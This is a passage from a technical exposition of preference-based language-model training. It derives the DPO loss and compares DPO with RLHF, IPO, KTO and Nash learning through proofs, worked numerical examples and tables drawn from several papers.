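$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The third step substitutes this reward into the Bradley-Terry formula, which needs the difference between two scores. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, since it is a sum over every possible response. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so in the fourth step it cancels. What remains is a loss that depends only on the policy and the reference policy:

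$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i^+\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^+\mid x_i)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i^-\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^-\mid x_i)}\right).$$

$Z(x)$ cancels because the zero point of the scores is arbitrary for each prompt. A preference model that used absolute scores would leave $Z(x)$ in the loss.

Lambert's *Lecture 6* shows that, in code, the loss takes four numbers per pair: the log-probability of each response under the policy being trained and under the reference policy. Suppose training has made the preferred response three times as likely as it was under the reference policy, and the rejected one a third as likely. With $\beta=0.1$, the score gap is $0.1\times(\ln 3+\ln 3)\approx 0.22$, and the predicted probability of the preference is 55%. For a prediction of 73%, training would have to raise the odds between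 the two responses to about 22,000 times their value under the reference policy.

The gradient for each pair has one term that raises the preferred response's log-probability and one that lowers the rejected response's. Both terms are weighted by $\beta(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the policy's implied scores give to the actual label. This is Elo's correction again, applied to the language model's parameters. Because both responses' probabilities depend on the same parameters, the two terms can interfere, and a single step can make the preferred response less likely.

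### Two claims about what DPO removes

As Rafailov and colleagues claimed, DPO needs no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. This matters in practice because stage two of RLHF requires the policy to write new responses throughout training, while DPO reuses a fixed dataset. In a test where a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO, the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF, at every distance from the reference policy. This held even when PPO could use the true rewards directly. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated DPO's output above human-written summaries 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. The models had at most 6 billion parameters, and the results concern how well DPO optimises its objective.

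DPO still depends on scores, although it is sometimes said to make no assumption about rewards. Rafailov and colleagues wrote that it relies on a theoretical preference model such as Bradley-Terry, and their subtitle calls the language model "secretly a reward model". The score of a response is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes DPO as "eliminating the need to explicitly model rewards". That is true if it means a separate network, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the method doesn't depend on scores at all.

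"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" also proves that for any reward function, some policy's log-ratios equal that function up to a constant for each prompt. Neither the Bradley-Terry predictions nor the best policy depends on that constant, so DPO can represent all sets of Bradley-Terry preferences and only those.

### The same policy, even when Bradley-Terry is false

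The original derivation of DPO assumes that judges follow the Bradley-Terry model. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves that even when judges don't follow this model, the best policy under DPO's loss is also the best policy under the RLHF objective with the fitted reward. This result, Proposition 4, requires the Bradley-Terry loss to have a finite minimiser for the given preference probabilities.

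To prove this, take any reward $r$ and let $\pi_r$ be the policy that is optimal for it. By the derivation above, the Bradley-Terry loss of $r$ equals the DPO loss of $\pi_r$. Suppose $r$ minimises the Bradley-Terry loss but some other policy $\pi'$ has a lower DPO loss than $\pi_r$. The log-ratios of $\pi'$ define a reward with a lower Bradley-Terry loss than $r$, which contradicts the choice of $r$. The proof assumes that rewards and policies can take any form, so that every reward has a matching policy and every policy a matching reward. It assumes nothing about the true preference probabilities except that they give a finite minimiser.

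DPO therefore inherits the errors of the Bradley-Terry fit. In Xing's three-response example, 60% of judges prefer A to B, but the best fit scores B about 0.12 higher than A. If the three responses are equally likely under the reference policy and $\beta=0.1$, both RLHF and DPO make B about 3.4 times as likely as A. The result about average win rates also applies to DPO. When both responses in each pair are drawn independently from the same distribution, the higher a response's average win rate, the more DPO raises its probability relative to the reference policy.

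### Unanimous labels push the gap to infinity

Proposition 4 requires a finite minimiser, but the loss on a real dataset rarely has one. If all the labels for a pair favour the same response, minimising the loss pushes the pair's score gap towards infinity, and this is always the case when a pair has only one label. Even with three judges who each have an 80% chance of preferring the better response, all three choose it about half the time.

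In DPO this undermines the KL penalty. The loss has no separate term that penalizes leaving the reference policy. To produce a score gap of $g$, the policy has to change the log-odds between the two responses by $g/\beta$. A large $\beta$ keeps that change small if $g$ is finite, but an infinite $g$ requires an infinite change for any $\beta$. The table shows the best policy for two responses that start out equally likely.

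| Judges who choose A | Best-fitting gap | Odds of A against B, $\beta=1$ | Odds of A against B, $\beta=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.10 | 3 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 99 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 100% | Infinite | Only A | Only A |

Azar and colleagues demonstrated the effect in simulations. They took 1,000 responses among which judges were indifferent, started from a uniform reference policy and drew 1,000 random comparisons. The correct policy was uniform, but DPO concentrated on a few responses that happened to win their comparisons. At low $\beta$, it gave responses that had lost every comparison they appeared in probabilities as low as $e^{-57}$. Raising $\beta$ barely helped. In a smaller version with 100 responses, the policy approached the uniform one as the number of labels grew.

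A reward model trained on the same labels has the same infinite optimum, but regularisation and early stopping keep its scores finite, so the KL penalty in stage two works as intended. If regularisation limits the gap for a unanimous pair to 3, a policy trained with $\beta=10$ favours the winner by only 1.35 to 1. Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting is an important reason why RLHF is robust in practice, and that DPO loses the underfitting by skipping the reward model. Developers can stop DPO early as well, but the stopping point then determines both how closely the policy fits the labels and how far it moves from the reference policy. Lambert points out that the dataset and $\beta$ fix in advance how far DPO's solution lies from the reference policy, whereas some reinforcement-learning runs adjust the penalty during training.

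The simulations gave each response its own free parameter. In a language model, pairs share parameters, so conflicting labels on similar pairs limit the gaps, as they do in a reward model. The theoretical optimum therefore exaggerates the damage from a single label, but it correctly shows that $\beta$ does not protect against it.

### When the loss has several minimisers

*Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model* (2025) questions the equivalence on different grounds. The Bradley-Terry model doesn't always have a unique maximum-likelihood estimate, so DPO's loss may have many minimisers. Only one of them matches the true reward up to a constant, and training may end at a different one.

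An example that Azar and colleagues give for a related loss shows how this happens. A prompt has three responses that are equally likely before training, and judges compare only the first two. DPO's loss then depends only on the ratio of the first two responses' probabilities. If 73% of judges prefer the first response and $\beta=1$, the loss is lowest when that ratio is about 2.7 to 1, whether the third response has a probability of 1% or 90%.

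This is consistent with Proposition 4, which pairs each minimiser of one loss with a minimiser of the other, whether or not the minimisers are unique. The reward model's loss also leaves the third response's score undetermined, and each possible score leads to a different policy in stage two. When the labels meet Ford's condition for finite scores, the minimiser is unique up to a constant that doesn't affect the policy.

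In practice the two methods may still choose different minimisers. RLHF uses whatever score the reward network gives the third response, while in DPO the result depends on how training on the other two responses happens to change the policy's probability for the third. Neither result comes from the judges. The 2025 paper proposes an energy-based model that always has a unique estimate, and reports better benchmark results than DPO. The unique estimate is a mathematical advantage, but it can't replace the missing judgments.

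### When the policy cannot express the reward

Proposition 4 also assumes that the policy can be any distribution over responses. A language model has far fewer parameters than possible responses, so it can't adjust each response's probability independently. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that if judges follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and labels are unlimited, DPO finds the reward closest to the judges' reward among those the policy can express. Closeness is measured by KL divergence, weighted by how often judges compared each pair.

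Their example has three responses, A, B and C, with true scores of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so raising A's probability lowers B's. The reference policy has $\theta=0$, which makes all three equally likely. The policy can only represent scores of the form $\alpha$, $-\alpha$ and 0, with $\alpha=\beta\theta$, and no value of $\alpha$ reproduces the true gaps. The best-fitting $\alpha$ depends on which pair the judges compared most. The table shows the extreme cases, with $\beta=1$.

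| Method and main comparison | $\alpha$ | Probabilities of A, B and C | Average true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, A against C | 1 | 67%, 9%, 24% | 0.85 |
| DPO, A against B | −0.5 | 19%, 51%, 31% | 1.20 |
| DPO, B against C | −2 | 2%, 87%, 12% | 1.75 |
| RLHF with the true scores | About −1 | 9%, 66%, 25% | 1.42 |

When judges mostly compare A with C, DPO correctly learns that A is better than C. It can fit this preference only by raising A's probability, which lowers the probability of B, the best response. The policy ends up worse than the one it started from. Poor coverage isn't the cause, since the reference policy gives every response a third of the probability. RLHF avoids the problem because it learns the scores first and then finds the best policy within its limits, so its policy doesn't depend on how often each pair is compared.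 The policy in the third DPO row has a higher average score than RLHF's only because it moves further from the reference policy than the KL penalty justifies.

The comparison favours RLHF by assuming a perfect reward model. A real reward model also has limited capacity and can misfit in the same way. It has an advantage only if it can express the true scores more easily than the policy can. This is plausible, because it outputs one number rather than a distribution over all text.

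Gopalan and colleagues propose a correction called AuxDPO, which adds a free number to the score of every response in the data to account for the part of the reward that the policy can't express. A penalty restricts the added numbers to this role by requiring that, if they were used as rewards, they would not move the policy away from the reference. In the three-response example, this forces A and B to receive the same correction, and $\alpha$ is −0.5 regardless of which pairs the judges compared. This matches the RLHF solution when the KL penalty is strong. The two differ at $\beta=1$, where RLHF moves further from the reference, because AuxDPO relies on an approximation that holds only near the reference policy.

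On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 25% before training, 27% after DPO on a general preference dataset and 39% after AuxDPO on the same data. When training used questions from the benchmark itself, it scored 47% with DPO and 52% with AuxDPO. These gains are consistent with the theory but don't confirm the mechanism, because the free number AuxDPO adds for each response could also help by absorbing the effect of mislabelled pairs.

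### Three sources of error, and the one that size can't reduce

Gopalan and colleagues assume that judges fit the Bradley-Terry model and ask what the policy can express. Wills and colleagues allow both to fail and add the effect of limited data. They measure DPO's excess loss, which is its average loss on new pairs minus the lowest loss that any predictor could achieve, including one that gives every pair its own probability. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the excess is at most

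$$\underbrace{C\,(\ell w)^{-4h/d}}_{\text{network capacity}}\;+\;\underbrace{\tfrac{1}{24}\,\mathcal{I}}_{\text{failure of additivity}}\;+\;\underbrace{8\,\mathfrak{R}_N+2M\sqrt{\tfrac{\log(2/\delta)}{2N}}}_{\text{finite data}}.$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\ell$, $w$ | Depth and width of the network, up to constants and a slowly growing factor |
| $h$ | Smoothness of the best-fitting scores, between 0 and 1 |
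| $d$ | Number of inputs that describe a prompt and response |
| $\mathcal{I}$ | Triangle-curl, the average squared log-odds around a random triangle of responses |
| $\mathfrak{R}_N$ | How well the network can fit random labels on $N$ examples |
| $M$ | Largest possible loss on one pair, finite because the scores have a fixed limit |
| $C$ | A constant |

A larger network reduces the first term but can increase the third, because its flexibility lets it fit noise more easily. More labels reduce the third. Neither change affects the second, which depends only on the judges and which responses they see. Wills and colleagues also prove that the excess can't fall below $\mathcal{I}a^2/6$ when the true and predicted preferences all lie between $a$ and $1-a$. A larger network can therefore remove the misfit that Gopalan and colleagues describe, but not the misfit from preferences that don't add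 up.

In the example with preferences of 70%, 70% and 75%, $\mathcal{I}$ is about 0.079 if both responses in a pair are random draws from the three. By the formula, the best achievable excess loss is then at most 0.0033 and, with $a=0.2$, at least 0.0005. The actual value is 0.0027. For comparison, random guessing has a loss of 0.69.

The capacity term describes what a large enough network could do, but it is a poor guide to how large the network must be. With $h=1$ and $d=100$, halving the term requires the product of depth and width to grow by a factor of about 33 million. Practical networks presumably do much better than this rate suggests, as with the similarly slow rate in Sun and colleagues' convergence bound.

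A low excess loss also limits how often the policy's implied scores put a pair in the wrong order. Wills and colleagues show that the scores' accuracy is below the best possible by at most the square root of twice the excess loss, so an excess of 0.0033 allows a gap of up to 8 percentage points. *Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) seems to contradict this by proving that a network can come close to the lowest DPO loss and still have a ranking error as high as 100%.

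The two results use different benchmarks. Mohri and Zhong compare a network with the best network of the same kind. In their example, two responses are so similar that every network in the class gives them almost the same score, although judges always prefer one of them. A network that scores the two equally then has nearly the lowest loss in its class but fails to rank the preferred one first. Wills and colleagues compare that network with a predictor free of this limit, which would have a loss near zero. The network's excess loss is then 0.69, and their bound allows any error rate.

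Mohri and Zhong's remedy is to require a minimum gap between the two scores, with a smaller gap for responses that are close in meaning. Misranking responses that mean nearly the same thing usually does little harm. But a network may also represent two medical answers that differ by one digit in a dose as nearly identical, and their order matters a great deal.

### The better response need not become the likelier one

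Even a perfect fit doesn't guarantee that the policy is more likely to write the response that judges prefer. DPO's score measures the change from the reference policy, and the reference policy may have started far on the wrong side. At the optimum,

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y^+\mid x)}{\pi^*(y^-\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}+\frac{r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)}{\beta}.$$

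Suppose the reference policy is 100 times as likely to write the rejected response as the preferred one, and 73% of judges choose the preferred one, which corresponds to a score gap of 1. With $\beta=1$, the best policy is still about 37 times as likely to write the rejected response. With $\beta=0.1$, it is about 220 times as likely to write the preferred one. In both cases, the policy's implied scores predict the 73% preference rate exactly.

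Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that this limits the equivalence itself. They say DPO and RLHF have the same objective if and only if the left-hand side above is positive for every pair in the data, which requires the reference policy's log-odds in favour of the preferred response to exceed $-\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)/\beta$. When this condition fails, they say, RLHF still converges to $\pi^*$, while DPO only pushes the policy's log-odds above those of the reference.

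That conclusion doesn't follow under the premises of Proposition 4. The derivation uses the difference between the policy's log-odds and the reference policy's, and it holds whatever the sign of either. In the example with $\beta=1$, DPO's loss over the whole population of judges is lowest when the log-odds have risen by exactly 1, which gives the same 37-to-1 policy as RLHF. DPO raises the log-odds further only when the labels are unanimous, in which case the loss has no finite minimiser. Yang and colleagues accept that RLHF also favours the rejected response in cases like the example, and call this the optimal trade-off between reward and the KL penalty. Their condition identifies when the policy shared by both methods ranks a pair as the judges do. They propose adding a constraint to the RLHF objective that favours the preferred response outright, which may be useful but changes the objective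 both methods started from.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measured how often real models pass this test. It defined ranking accuracy as the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Most of the models it tested, including Llama 2 Chat and Zephyr, scored below 60% on common preference datasets.

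The reference policy doesn't fully explain this. On one dataset with several judges per pair, Chen and colleagues used the formula above to calculate the accuracy that perfect training would have achieved. Depending on the model, the median estimate across a range of $\beta$ values was 93% to 99%, while the actual accuracies were 40% to 42%. Adjusting for length raised the actual accuracies to 53% or 54%. Length matters because every extra word lowers a response's probability, and judges often prefer longer responses.

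Most of the shortfall therefore came from training that ended far from the optimum. Chen and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO. By the time the loss on held-out data was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference policy had ranked wrongly. The loss had fallen steadily, mostly because the gap had widened on pairs already in the right order.

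They also calculated how low the loss on a pair must go before the policy ranks the preferred response above the rejected one. The loss starts at 0.69 for every pair. If the reference policy's log-odds favour the rejected response by $c$, it has to fall to $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. The table uses $\beta=0.1$.

| Reference log-odds for the rejected response, $c$ | Loss needed to reverse the order | Preference the policy must predict |
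|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.31 | 73% |
| 30 | 0.05 | 95% |
| 50 | 0.007 | 99.3% |

If each extra token (a word or part of one) lowers a response's log-probability by one unit on average, a pair whose preferred response is 50 tokens longer starts in the last row of the table. A policy that correctly predicts a 75% preference will never make the preferred response in such a pair the more likely one.

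These models are now old, and ranking accuracy is a doubtful measure of quality, as Chen and colleagues say. A long response from a dataset usually has a negligible probability under any policy, so a model's ranking of two such responses is weak evidence of what it will write. In their own DPO run, ranking accuracy and the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the model's output rose together at first, but later the accuracy kept rising while the output got worse.

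The loss also allows the probabilities of both responses to fall, because it depends on their ratio. Suppose the preferred response drops from 4% to 2% and the rejected one from 4% to 0.5%. The odds between them have moved from 1:1 to 4:1 and the loss is lower, but 5.5 percentage points of probability have gone to other responses. Lambert shows a DPO run on a model with about a billion parameters in which the preferred response's log-probability drifted down even as the gap between the two responses widened.

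A fall in a response's probability can be correct. In the exact solution, a response loses probability whenever $e^{r/\beta}$ is below $Z(x)$, the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ under the reference policy, so a decent response should lose probability to better ones. In RLHF, the reward model scores the responses that gain the lost probability. DPO's loss contains no term for responses outside the dataset, so whether the probability goes to better or worse responses than the two the judges saw depends on how the language model generalises.

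## Methods that claim to do without Bradley-Terry

Identity preference optimization (IPO), KTO and Nash learning are the best-known attempts to train on people's judgments without the Bradley-Terry model, and each drops a different part of it. For each method, we can ask whether it needs additive log-odds, whether it reduces each response to a single score, whether it needs pairs whose two responses are drawn independently, and whether it treats the judges as one fixed population.

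### How IPO gets its squared loss

Azar and colleagues introduced IPO in the same paper that proved DPO's equivalence to RLHF. They kept the stage-two objective but replaced the fitted reward with the probability of winning a comparison:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[p(y\succ y')\big]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution of responses in the dataset, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the KL penalty, as $\beta$ does in DPO. The two have different letters because the same penalty has a stronger effect against a probability, which can't exceed 1, than against an unbounded score.

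For a single response $y$, the first term is the average win rate against $\mu$, written $w(y)$ below. The best policy has the same form as in RLHF, with $w$ as the reward:

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{w(y)/\tau}.$$

Nobody knows $w$, so the method needs a loss that uses only labels. Let $u(y)=\log\big(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$, and let $h=u(y)-u(y')$ for two responses $y$ and $y'$. At the best policy, $h$ equals $\big(w(y)-w(y')\big)/\tau$ for every pair. Minimising the average squared difference between the two sides of this equation would find that policy.

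Azar and colleagues then replace the unknown $w(y)-w(y')$ with the label $I$, which is 1 if the judge prefers $y$ and 0 otherwise. For any particular pair this looks like a mistake, because the average of $I$ is $p(y\succ y')$ and not a difference between two win rates. The errors cancel across pairs, though. When we expand the squares, the only term that involves both the policy and the preferences is the product with $h$, and it has the same average either way:

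$$\mathbb{E}[h\,I]=\mathbb{E}[u(y)\,w(y)]-\mathbb{E}\big[u(y')\,(1-w(y'))\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(2w-1)\,u\big],$$

$$\mathbb{E}\big[h\,(w(y)-w(y'))\big]=2\,\mathbb{E}[u\,w]-2\,\mathbb{E}[u]\,\mathbb{E}[w]=\mathbb{E}\big[(2w-1)\,u\big].$$

The second line relies on independent draws, which allow the average of $u(y)\,w(y')$ to split into a product. It also requires both responses to come from $\mu$, so that the average of $w$ is one half. Counting each label in both orders then gives the loss for one pair:

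$$\left(h(y^+,y^-)-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2.$$

The loss moves the gap for every label towards the same target, which is 5 when $\tau=0.1$. A gap of 5 multiplies the reference policy's odds of the preferred response over the other by 148. The loss rises if the gap exceeds the target, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Conflicting labels partly cancel, so if a share $p$ of judges prefer the first of two responses, the gap settles at $(2p-1)/(2\tau)$.

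### When every judge agrees

Suppose two responses are equally common in the data and equally likely under the reference policy, and every judge prefers the first. Half of the first response's opponents are copies of itself, which it beats half the time, so its average win rate is $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot1=\tfrac34$. The other response has a win rate of $\tfrac14$. IPO's optimal policy therefore produces the first response with probability $\sigma(0.5/\tau)$, while DPO's produces it with probability 1 at any penalty strength.

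| Judges who choose the first response | IPO, $\tau=1$ | DPO, $\beta=1$ | IPO, $\tau=10$ | DPO, $\beta=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 56% | 75% | 51% | 53% |
| 99% | 62% | 99% | 51% | 61% |
| 100% | 62% | 100% | 51% | 100% |

Under IPO, raising agreement from 99% to 100% makes almost no difference, because the average win rate barely changes. Azar and colleagues also trained models with DPO and IPO on three responses with one label per pair, where A beat both B and C, and B beat C. The DPO model ended up producing only A, however strong the penalty. IPO's solution at $\tau=1$ gives A a probability of 45%, B 32% and C 23%.

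This is an advantage for datasets with one label per pair. But it comes from using a bounded reward, which can't represent very large differences. A response that 99.99% of judges prefer to the alternative gets almost the same reward as one that 99% prefer, while Bradley-Terry would make its score lead over the alternative twice as large.

### The same ranking with different gaps

Azar and colleagues say that IPO bypasses the Bradley-Terry assumption. IPO drops the logistic curve and additivity, since an average win rate exists for any set of preferences, including cyclic ones, but it still scores each response with a single number. In *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, Hu, He and Wipf (2024) write IPO as RLHF with the average win rate as the reward. They add that the squared loss matches this objective provided the pairs come from the distribution used to define the win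 rate.

With independent draws and unrestricted scores, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by average win rate, as IPO does, so the two methods differ only in the sizes of the gaps between responses. IPO therefore makes the same error as Bradley-Terry in Xing's example, ranking B above A even though 60% of judges prefer A.

Azar and colleagues report an example that seems to contradict this. It has four responses with the following win rates.

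| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Against 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 50% | 99% | 25% | 25% | 49.75% |
| Response 2 | 1% | 50% | 75% | 25% | 37.75% |
| Response 3 | 75% | 25% | 50% | 25% | 43.75% |
| Response 4 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 50% | 68.75% |

The paper reports that, with $\tau=0.1$, IPO picked response 4 and DPO picked response 1 because of its 99% win rate against response 2. The printed probabilities don't support the claim about DPO if the pairs are independent, uniform draws. Response 4 has the highest average win rate, so a Bradley-Terry fit also ranks it first, with a score about 0.85 above response 1's. Averaging the log-odds also puts response 4 first, by 0.82 to 0.60. Both methods should therefore prefer response 4, although DPO moves much further from the reference policy. With a uniform reference policy and a penalty of 0.1, DPO's optimum makes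 response 4 about 5,000 times as likely as response 1, and IPO's makes it 6.7 times as likely. The reported DPO result may have come from uneven sampling or too few labels.

### Sampling matters even more to IPO

If the preferences follow Bradley-Terry exactly, DPO's optimum doesn't depend on how often each response appears in the data. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that it does in every other case. IPO's optimum depends on these frequencies even under Bradley-Terry, because IPO optimizes an average win rate, which always depends on the opponents.

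Suppose the Bradley-Terry model is true and responses A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The table shows IPO's solution with a uniform reference policy and $\tau=0.1$.

| Share of A, B and C in the data | Odds of A against B | Odds of B against C |
|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 7.7 to 1 | 7.7 to 1 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 9.3 to 1 | 5.3 to 1 |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 5.3 to 1 | 9.3 to 1 |

DPO with $\beta=1$ gives odds of 2.7 to 1 for both pairs in all three rows.

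The order stays the same in this table. According to Chen and colleagues, if the preferences satisfy strong transitivity, no choice of sampling distribution can make IPO reverse the order of two responses. The 70-70-75 triangle satisfies strong transitivity, although it violates additivity. Xing's example does not, because judges prefer A to C less often than B to C.

Chen and colleagues prove that, without strong transitivity, for every sampling distribution there are preferences under which IPO fails to rank first a response that a majority prefers to every other. However, for any such majority favourite, some distribution leads IPO to rank it first. If nearly all the sampled opponents are copies of the favourite, it wins about half its comparisons and every rival wins fewer than half. In the three-player example from Bertrand and colleagues, player 1 is favoured against both others, but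 player 2 has the higher average win rate. IPO ranks player 1 first when player 3 makes up less than a ninth of the sample.

A developer can't choose such a distribution without already knowing the favourite. Sampling from a good policy would help, because it produces popular responses more often. But Chen and colleagues show that, for some preferences that contain no cycle, IPO can't recover the complete ranking under any sampling distribution.

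The derivation of IPO's squared loss also fails when the responses in a pair aren't drawn independently. Suppose judges compare A with B and B with C, preferring the first response 70% of the time in each case, but never compare A with C. IPO then puts A ahead of C by $0.4/\tau$. If judges would prefer A to C 75% of the time, independent draws from all three responses would give a lead of only $0.3/\tau$. At $\tau=0.1$, the odds of A over C are 55 to 1 in the first case and 20 to 1 in the second.

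In this situation IPO fits its own preference model. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) show in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* that the squared loss recovers the true scores when the preference probability is one half plus half the score difference. Because this link function is linear, the amounts by which probabilities exceed one half add up, whereas in Bradley-Terry the log-odds do. If A is preferred to B 70% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, the linear model implies that A is preferred to C 90% of the time, even further from 75% than the 84.5% implied by Bradley-Terry. Agarwal and colleagues consider the linear model less realistic than Bradley-Terry.

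### Squared against logistic loss in training

Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless favour the squared loss, because it is easier to optimise well. They bound the distance between the trained policy and the best policy the loss could identify. The bound shrinks as the loss curves more sharply around its minimum. The squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, while the logistic loss flattens exponentially as the gap between two responses grows. A policy can therefore have nearly the lowest logistic loss and still be far from the best policy.

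One experiment compared the logistic and squared losses on a 770-million-parameter model that summarises Reddit posts, using Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra to compare the model's summaries with those of the reference policy. Both losses improved the model at a similar rate at first. With the logistic loss, quality peaked after about 2,000 training steps and then collapsed, while with the squared loss it stayed near its peak. By the end of training, the average gap in log-probability ratios was about 73 under the logistic loss and 4.7 under the squared loss.

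This result agrees with the analysis of unanimous labels, but it is evidence about stability, not about whether the judges' preferences were additive. Stopping the logistic run at its peak would also have avoided the collapse. The experiment used one small model and one task.

IPO and DPO share another limitation. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, prove that neither method can improve the policy on prompts where the reference policy is poor without moving it away from the ideal on prompts where the reference is already ideal. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A and 30% prefer B, and the ideal policy writes them in those proportions. If the reference policy already does so, training should leave it unchanged. With a penalty of 1, IPO raises A's share to 74% and DPO raises it to 84%. Whether this is a fault depends on the developer's aim, since a developer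 who wants the most popular answer would welcome the change.

### KTO: one response at a time

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that trains on single responses instead of pairs, each labeled only as desirable or undesirable. A developer can therefore use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from a chat window. The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. The paper reports that KTO matched or exceeded methods trained on pairs, for models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters.

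The score is again the log-ratio $u$. KTO compares it with a reference point $z$, an estimate of how far the policy as a whole has moved from the reference policy. The value of a response is

$$v=\begin{cases}\sigma\big(\beta(u-z)\big) & \text{if the label is "desirable"},\\[2pt] \sigma\big(\beta(z-u)\big) & \text{if the label is "undesirable"},\end{cases}$$

and the loss is $1-v$, with optional weights for datasets that have many more labels of one kind. The curve is logistic, as in Bradley-Terry, but it has a different job. It describes how much a gain or loss matters, with diminishing returns in both directions, and it doesn't predict what a judge will choose.

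The difference shows when judges disagree. Suppose a share $q$ of judges call a response desirable, and let $s=\sigma(\beta(u-z))$. With equal weights, the average loss is

$$q(1-s)+(1-q)s=q-(2q-1)\,s.$$

This is a straight line in $s$. If more than half the judges approve, the loss keeps falling as $s$ rises towards 1. If fewer than half approve, it keeps falling as $s$ drops towards 0. Approval rates of 51% and 99% push the policy in the same direction, although the second pushes much harder. KTO's scores therefore don't measure approval, as those of an ordinary logistic regression would by settling at $s=q$.

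In KTO, $\beta$ may therefore not keep the policy near the reference policy. When pairwise labels for two responses to a prompt are split into single labels, the winner counts as desirable and the loser as undesirable. Because KTO holds $z$ fixed within each update, every update then favours the majority's choice, whatever the value of $\beta$. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that KTO's optimal policy in this case produces only the majority's choice. They regard this as an advantage over DPO, which can leave the minority's choice more likely if the reference policy strongly favoured it.

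KTO also gives little weight to labels that the policy strongly contradicts. If a desirable response has $\beta(u-z)=-6$, the gradient is about a hundredth of its maximum, whereas DPO's would be close to its own maximum. This reduces the effect of misclicks, but also of rare, correct warnings about bad responses.

KTO doesn't need additivity because it doesn't model comparisons, but it still gives each response a single score. It uses labels on single responses instead of pairs, so it assumes that "desirable" means much the same thing to every judge and on every prompt. Comparing two responses cancels any leniency that affects both, as in the rating experiments by Lee and colleagues, but labeling a single response does not. The table shows two prompts on which judges prefer answer A to answer B.

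| Prompt | Approve of A | Approve of B | KTO's push on A | KTO's push on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 80% | Up | Up |
| Hard | 40% | 20% | Down | Down |

The term $z$ can't correct for this, because it measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, not how difficult the prompt is. In practice, KTO also uses a single estimate of $z$ for each batch of examples.

Splitting preference pairs into single labels for KTO doesn't create a common standard, because each label still depends on the other response in the pair. If a judge compares two excellent answers, the loser becomes an example of what to avoid. A response's share of "desirable" labels equals the share of comparisons it won, and KTO rewards responses that win more than half the time and penalises the rest.

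### Nash learning: the game

Nash learning gives up the single score. Munos, Valko and colleagues proposed it in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). They treat training as a game in which two players each choose a policy, both policies answer the same prompt, and a judge picks the better answer. A player's payoff is the probability of winning,

$$P(\pi\succ\pi')=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi'}\big[p(y\succ y')\big].$$

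The two players have the same options, and their payoffs sum to 1. A theorem John von Neumann proved in 1928 therefore implies that some policy wins at least half the time against every other policy. This policy is the game's Nash equilibrium, and it exists even if the preferences form a cycle.

Suppose judges prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 70% and C to A 60%. Each response loses to another, so no single response is the best one to write every time. The equilibrium is a mixture of the three, with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$, against which every response wins exactly half its comparisons. A's advantage over B must balance its disadvantage against C, so $0.4\,b=0.1\,c$. Similarly, for B, $0.2\,c=0.4\,a$. Therefore $c$ is twice $a$, and $b$ is half of $a$.

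| Response | Average win rate against the other two | Probability at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| A | 65% | 29% |
| B | 40% | 14% |
| C | 45% | 57% |

A method based on average win rates ranks A first, but a policy that always wrote A would lose to C 60% of the time. If all three preferences were equally strong, the equilibrium policy would write each response a third of the time.

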